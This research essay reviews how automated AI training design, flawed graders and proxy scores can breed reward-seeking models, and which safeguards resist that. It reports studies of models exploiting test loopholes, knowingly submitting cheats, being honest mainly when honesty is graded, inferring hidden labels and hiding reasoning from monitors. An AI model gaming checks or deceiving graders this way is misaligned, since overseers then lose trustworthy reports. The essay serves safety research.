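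But a habit of doing what the user asked can benefit from all 1,000 environments too, as long as the graders reward it. Variety by itself therefore favours general habits over narrow tricks, but is little help in predicting which general habit wins. Reward-seeking has an advantage over faithful behaviour only where a grader rewards something that people don't want. The quality of the graders may matter more than the number of environments. A designer that adds hundreds of hastily written environments could favour general habits through the added variety, and reward-seeking in particular through flawed graders.

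Arguments like these are still mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to test them called trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during RL.

### What a model learns before it starts to cheat

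A flawed grader can change a model well before its behaviour looks wrong. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems graded by tests with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that is treated as equal to anything, so the program passed every comparison with the right answer. To measure whether the programs really worked, they used a complete set of tests that played no part in the training.

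For a model with 14 billion parameters, the pass rate on the training tests rose to 0.86, but the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. A designer that compared training methods on 100-step runs would have stopped near the peak and had no warning of the fall.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues also showed the model finished programs and asked whether they solved the problem, whether the tests would accept them, and why. Other language models scored the answers. Before cheating became common, the model got better first at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting whether the tests would accept it, and then at spotting what the tests failed to check. Checkpoints that rarely cheated but scored highly on these questions went on to cheat a lot, so two models with the same low rate of cheating can differ in how likely they are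 to cheat later in training.

The model's account of its own behaviour changed too. At step 40, it used the always-equal object and seemed to treat this as a correct solution. At step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it anyway.

Unwanted traits can also come from the grader. Many training recipes use a second language model as a judge, which the designer can change. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's hidden traits can pass to a model trained only on the judge's scores. In one set-up with a Llama model, the trained model moved towards the judge's trait in 40 of 42 combinations of judge and traits. In another set-up, shifts towards and away from the judge's trait nearly cancelled out. No quantity measured before training reliably predicted how much would pass to the model in each of nine conditions, so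 it would be hard to screen out such judges in advance.

### Reasoning that people can check

Current language models write out much of their reasoning before they act. People or other models can check this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well this works. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching its actions alone, and longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

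Almost no design scores include monitorability, and some may work against it. Suppose two training methods produce equally accurate models, but one model writes half as much. Its answers take less compute, so a search that also scores compute use would select that model's training method, leaving people less to read when they monitor it. Monitorability would then be like the omitted property in the earlier two-property example.

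*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) shows that training can reduce or increase monitorability. The researchers first reduced it in several models, for example by making them compress their reasoning or by training them directly against a monitor. They then trained the models to keep as much information as possible about the coming answer in their written reasoning. This restored much of the lost monitorability and also increased it in models that had not been damaged. A designer could use such a method, but it would need a reason to, such as a term for monitorability in its score.

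More training doesn't always make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A model that can control what its reasoning shows could hide things from a monitor, but OpenAI found that models are surprisingly poor at this. Larger models had more control, but it fell quickly with more post-training. Monitorability also depends on some factors outside the training stage that most designers work on. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

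A model's written reasoning can also fail to show that it is aware of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

### Putting alignment into the score

If a search neglects whatever its score leaves out, the obvious remedy is to include alignment in the score. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is the best evidence that automated design can improve alignment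 when the target is clear. However, people had already described each failure well enough to measure it, and a search can't reduce a failure that nobody has thought to test for.

A better alignment score may also reflect improvement only in situations like those tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is a different task. A designer that saw only the test score could easily choose the first method, because it is the most direct way to raise that score.

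Other results are more encouraging. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to train models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, which here means accepting correction. OpenAI reports that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial prompts meant to undo them.

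Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B after only 100 training steps. The effect was much weaker on two other models. They suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for those models and that the newer models had less room to improve. Alignment training can evidently carry over to new situations, but it is hard to predict for which models.

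Reward-seeking makes all such scores harder to interpret. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and 13% of the time when it believed the opposite. An honesty benchmark run under the first condition would have rated it highly. A search that includes an honesty score will favour methods that produce models good at noticing when honesty is being graded as much as methods that produce honest models.

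Correcting the reward may leave the same ambiguity. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model to the complete tests partway through training, it stopped cheating openly. But it could still explain how to exploit the old tests when asked, and it quickly resumed cheating when the flawed tests came back. Someone who measured only how often the model cheated after the switch would have thought the problem was solved.

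### Does automation add anything except speed?

A sceptic could accept this evidence and still argue that it has little to do with automated design. People designed the training that made o3 side with its grader, and people also choose methods by benchmark scores. On this view, the risk applies to machine learning in general, and an AI designer only produces the same problem sooner.

Speed can still be harmful if new methods arrive faster than anyone can study their effects. The reward-seeking results for o3 appeared in July 2026, more than a year after OpenAI released the model. Højmark and colleagues' method also requires two fine-tuned copies of a model for every comparison, so testing 64 candidate training methods on just one pair of preferences would take 128 fine-tuned models.

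A larger search can also increase the risk of selecting a method that produces reward-seeking agents. Suppose that one training method in ten produces them. If reward-seeking has no effect on the score, the top-scoring method has a 10% chance of producing such agents, whether the search tried one method or 64. But if reward-seeking raises the score by one standard deviation of the variation in scores caused by other differences between methods, the chance for the best of 64 is about 47%.

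There is some evidence that reward-seeking raises scores. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader during training tasks, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. Nobody has measured how large this advantage is across training methods, so the 47% only illustrates how much a modest advantage could matter.

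The sceptic can reply that human research is also a search. If 64 teams each publish a training method and everyone adopts the one with the best benchmark results, the same arithmetic applies. But people who adopt a method usually also use the resulting model, read some of its output, and sometimes reject it for reasons no benchmark covers, whereas an automated search rejects only what its score penalises. An automated search can, however, run every available alignment test on every candidate, which few human teams have time to do. Whether it is riskier than human design therefore depends largely on which tests it runs and whether they can distinguish a faithful model from one that has learned what graders like.

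## Which safeguards keep the score tied to what people want?

The most common safeguard is a hidden test. The people running the search withhold some data or whole tasks and test the finished algorithm on them, which shows whether it works only on the tasks used to design it. DiscoGen creates its held-out code only after the agent has finished, and MLS-Bench locks the code that measures the result. But if a designer can check its hidden score repeatedly, it gradually fits the algorithm to the hidden test as well.

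### How repeated queries wear out a hidden test

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on prediction contests that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden answers, each 0 or 1:

1. The participant submits many lists of random guesses.
2. The participant keeps the lists that got at least half of the answers right.
3. For each question, the participant takes the majority answer among those lists.

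A random list gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the lists kept in the second step average about 50.6%. If the participant began with 1,000 lists, about 500 are kept, and their majority vote gets about 61% of the hidden answers right but still gets 50% on new questions. The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers. A designer can produce this gain unintentionally, because a search that keeps whatever did well on the hidden test and combines what it kept follows much the same steps.

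### The Ladder

Contest organisers usually respond by limiting the number of submissions or rounding the scores. Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, instead limits when a participant learns anything new. It uses losses, so lower is better, and a fixed margin η:

1. The Ladder computes the loss of the new submission on the hidden data.
2. If this is more than η below the last reported loss, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it.
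3. Otherwise it repeats the last reported loss.

With a margin of 0.01, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Loss on hidden data | Has to be below | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.304 | – | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.283 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.276 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

After the second submission, the participant can't tell whether that submission's loss was 0.297 or 0.9. Random guesses rarely set a record, and each record makes the next one harder to set, so the majority-vote attack gains very little.

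Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the reported loss differs from the true loss of the best submission so far by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers. This holds however the participant uses earlier replies. With 4,000 hidden answers, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this bound by only about 13%, whereas √k grows 32-fold. But the bound is weak for small tests. For 4,000 answers and 1,000 submissions, it guarantees accuracy only to within about 0.22, even with the best choice of margin. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) with a randomised version.

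The Ladder did much better in experiments than the bound guarantees. Under the attack, an ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance. Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets its own margin, at about one standard error, on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, and the top ten hardly changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder barely distorts a ranking when there is little overfitting to correct.

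The Ladder reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, which hinders an automated search more than a contest. A designer whose ideas each lower the loss by 0.003 would get no sign that any of them works until it had combined several. Parallel agents add another problem because each may count as a separate participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. This implies that nine agents that share their findings should also share one Ladder.

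In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, some agents inferred hidden labels from small changes in their score. The Ladder would have hindered them, because changing one answer in 1,000 moves accuracy by 0.001, which a margin of 0.01 would normally hide. The Ladder would help less against lucky seeds, because it estimates the loss of one trained model. A lucky seed may produce a model that really is better than usual, even though the next model trained with the same algorithm will probably be ordinary.

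### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use the visible data to decide how much to reveal about the hidden data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The designer asks how well a candidate does.
2. Thresholdout computes the candidate's score on the visible data and on the hidden data.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the visible score, which the designer could already work out.
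4. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with a little noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, a candidate that scores 72% on the visible data and 70% on the hidden data gets the reply 72%. One that scores 85% and 71% gets a reply close to 71%, and the designer uses up one unit of the budget. Because of the noise, no single hidden item has much effect on the replies, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues proved that this limits how far anyone can overfit by using the replies. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

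One experiment used 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden examples whose labels were pure chance. A simulated analyst picked the 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. The ordinary hidden test measured its accuracy at above 63%, although no method could do better than 50% on new data. With Thresholdout, the estimate was accurate to within the threshold of 4 points. When 20 of the variables did carry some information, the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so it supports the method in practice more than it tests the theorem.

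Both mechanisms assume that the hidden items are numerous, independent and drawn from one source. Those items can be thousands of test questions for a trained model, but for a learning algorithm they are tasks, so three held-out datasets are a sample of three, however many questions each contains. Thresholdout also can't distinguish overfitting from difficulty, so it would use up its budget quickly if the held-out tasks were harder than the design tasks.

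Even a perfectly protected test removes only the errors that differ between visible and hidden data. For example, always choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem also worked on new problems, so hiding the test problems would not have ruled out that strategy.

### Richer scores

Adding more measures to the designer's score addresses the problem of omitted qualities, but it also matters how the score combines them. Suppose that algorithm A scores 95 for accuracy, 90 for speed and 25 for consistency between runs, while B scores 68, 70 and 66. The average favours A, by 70 to 68. If only the lowest score counts, B wins by 66 to 25, because A's accuracy and speed can no longer make up for its inconsistency.

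Counting only the lowest score makes the search more sensitive to noise. If an algorithm's true score is 70 on each of five measures, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of the five will be 67.7 on average. The search may then focus mostly on whichever quality has the noisiest test. Someone also has to decide how much inconsistency is as bad as a given loss of accuracy, and which algorithm wins can depend on that choice.

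More varied design tasks help guard against tricks that work on only one task. Prompts tuned on 30 discovery tasks did better on held-out datasets than prompts tuned on one, and LPG improved with more toy training environments. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of tasks.

Anthropic's automated researchers, which reduced ten alignment failures, faced a richer evaluation. They had to improve safety benchmarks while preserving the model's capabilities. The best method for reducing deception also made the model safer in Petri, a separate audit that uses multi-turn conversations, and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The separate audit is the most valuable of these checks because an improvement that merely suited the benchmark would probably not have appeared there.

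These safeguards don't protect a quality that nobody thought to measure. Taking the lowest of five scores leaves out a sixth quality, and grading a thousand tasks for accuracy doesn't measure honesty. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, optimising a proxy that included three of the four attributes still drove the omitted one to zero.

### Stopping early

Stopping a search early prevents it from reaching the point where quality falls while the score keeps rising. Quality peaked and then fell in Gao and colleagues' curves, and in the programming model that Beigi and colleagues trained against flawed tests. This peak is hard to locate, and research systems, as Akhbari describes them, stop when the score stalls or the budget runs out, regardless of true quality.

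One safeguard is to check results against a second measure that is closer to what people want and that the search doesn't optimise. "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms", the paper that introduced Lion, did this by testing promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger. But if the designer checks the second measure after every step and continues from whichever step did best, the search starts to optimise that measure too, which makes it a less reliable check.

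Keeping the result close to a known algorithm can have a similar effect. In their 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues asked a language model to improve the part of PPO, a standard RL method, that penalises large changes of policy. Its versions did significantly worse than a neural network on the design tasks but did best in new environments, probably because they stayed close to PPO. Goldie and colleagues also trained a fresh network of the same size to imitate a learned rule, which often improved results in new environments and needed no further experience. Imitation didn't fix rules that were poor to begin with, and it failed for an optimiser with a long memory. Stopping early or staying close to PPO also means missing any large improvement further away.

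### Auditing candidates during the search

An audit is a check for candidates that earned their score in an unacceptable way. Akhbari distinguishes scoring a finished product from scoring the whole record of how an agent made it. Only an evaluator with access to the record can penalise a good model whose training data included the test questions.

Leaving the audit until the end is risky because an undetected exploit in an evolutionary search passes to every descendant. Language-model agents also tend to repeat an exploit once they have found one. In Roth and colleagues' Wordle experiments, the agents often needed several games to find an exploit, so an audit of only the first few experiments would have missed many cases.

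Reading every record takes too many people, and Roth and colleagues consider language-model judges unreliable and expensive. They planted their own loopholes, such as a hidden file containing the solution, so that a simple program could log each time an agent used one. This makes detection certain, but only for the planted loopholes. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs. Across twelve models, the rate was 12.7% for the hidden solution and 34.8% for the bug. Agents exploited the loopholes less often when explicitly forbidden to, but they did not stop.

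An audit also has to get better as the search gets larger. Suppose that one candidate in ten uses an exploit, that these candidates outscore all the others, and that the audit catches 90% of them. In a search of 100 candidates, the chance that an exploit goes undetected and wins is 63%. An audit that catches 99% lowers this to about 10%, but with 1,000 candidates it is 63% again.

This calculation assumes that the audit misses exploits at random. If the designer learns which candidates failed, it can look for exploits that the audit never catches, and passing the audit becomes part of the proxy. One remedy is to use some audits during the search and reserve a different one for the winning candidate.

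### Can experts or models judge research without a score?

Human judgement complements these measurements because people can notice problems that no test covers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models can substitute for that judgement. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred.

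Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and in which the scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion, but 68% for confident preferences afterwards.

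On the final 92 pairs, researchers agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate uses scores from a different researcher for each proposal in a pair. Agreement was 83% on pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance.

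Even the 60% may be partly luck. It is the best result from many models, and it is less than two standard deviations above chance, since guessing on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so there is no clear sign that this kind of judgement improves with general ability, though the test is too small to rank the models.

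The human figure also has weaknesses. One reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used very little reasoning and had no web search. The labels also record which proposals experts preferred, and nobody has carried them out to see which were better.

Models can do better when research has a measurable outcome. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wen and co-workers (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Models may therefore be least dependable as reviewers on questions that no score can settle, which is where review matters most. The prompt can matter as much as the model. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught only 5.4%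 of unsound research proposals under a standard prompt. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the model then accepted only 74.4% of the sound proposals, down from 100%.

### Can people review an algorithm they don't understand?

A finished algorithm is easier to review than a proposal because it has results to examine and sometimes code to read. Goldie and colleagues rated programs written by a language model as highly readable, partly because the model explains each one in plain words, and neural networks as almost impossible to interpret. These ratings are the researchers' own impressions and don't come from a test in which readers looked for faults. The model's explanations also need checking, as POISE's "analytic variance" showed.

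For a neural network, a symbolic summary might help. An evolutionary search looks for a formula whose outputs match the network's on artificial inputs. Goldie and colleagues rated these formulas as only moderately readable, since they tend to contain many constants that obscure what they do. The search already worked poorly with eight inputs. For OPEN, the optimiser with about twenty inputs, it produced almost constant formulas that were useless for training.

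Rules with a memory are even harder to write as formulas. LPG takes 19 inputs at each step, so a formula covering 20 steps would need 380 variables, which Goldie and colleagues judged infeasible. A formula for DiscoRL's much larger network seems even less feasible.

A small learned rule can be summarised for human review. Researchers turned LPO, a learned rule with seven inputs, into a short formula by hand. But if a laboratory keeps using the original network, reviewing the formula won't show where the two differ. The differences are likely to be largest on unusual inputs that the formula was never fitted to. It would be safer to test the formula as a new algorithm and then use it in place of the network.

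People can also restrict what a rule can do, so that they don't need to understand everything inside it. LPO learns a penalty for changing the policy. A theory called mirror learning provides guarantees for any such penalty that is never negative and whose value and slope are zero when the policy stays the same. LPO's designers built its network to meet these conditions whatever weights the search found. But the guarantees cover only the learning process, so they would hold equally for an agent learning from a bad reward.

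Black-box experiments also help. Luo learned something about DiscoRL's slow memory by rescaling rewards and moving memories between agents, without reading the weights. Researchers can learn only about what they think to test with such experiments. This limitation is a smaller problem for an opaque optimiser than for an opaque rule that shapes an assistant's honesty.

### What does human endorsement mean?

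A laboratory that describes an algorithm as human-approved could mean any of three things:

| What the person approves | What the person examines | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The score | The measures, tasks and rules, before the search | The search raises the score in a way nobody foresaw |
| The algorithm | The code, the record of the search and fresh tests | The algorithm produces agents with goals that no test revealed |
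| The agents | The behaviour of models trained with the algorithm | The next model differs, or a model behaves well only when it expects a grader |

Human approval of the score is the easiest safeguard to provide and the weakest. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the score for their weak-to-strong experiment themselves, but still disqualified entries that raised it through exploits. They had approved the score as a way to measure progress, but that didn't mean they approved of every way to raise it.

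Approval of an algorithm should depend on how it got its results. For example, anyone who approved a method based on the write-ups in Epoch's InnovationEval would have been misled. This kind of approval, along with fresh tests, is probably enough for an optimiser. If the method trains an assistant, someone also has to examine the agents it produces, and repeat this when the method is used on a new model or new data.

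Chan and colleagues say a person oversees research to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, a definition that applies to all three. A signature from someone who can't follow the work, or who has no real power to reject it, doesn't count as oversight. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight that research needs and what it gets.

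Automation could widen this gap, because AI systems produce more research to review, their results may be harder to understand, and people who no longer do the experiments may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave far more detailed records than people do, and researchers who no longer have to write code have more time to check it. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to measure the effects, for instance by recording how researchers spend their time and checking past work for defects that escaped review.

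A laboratory could test its reviewers by adding a few algorithms with known faults to the ones they review. If the reviewers approve most of the faulty ones, their approval of the others is weak evidence that those are sound.
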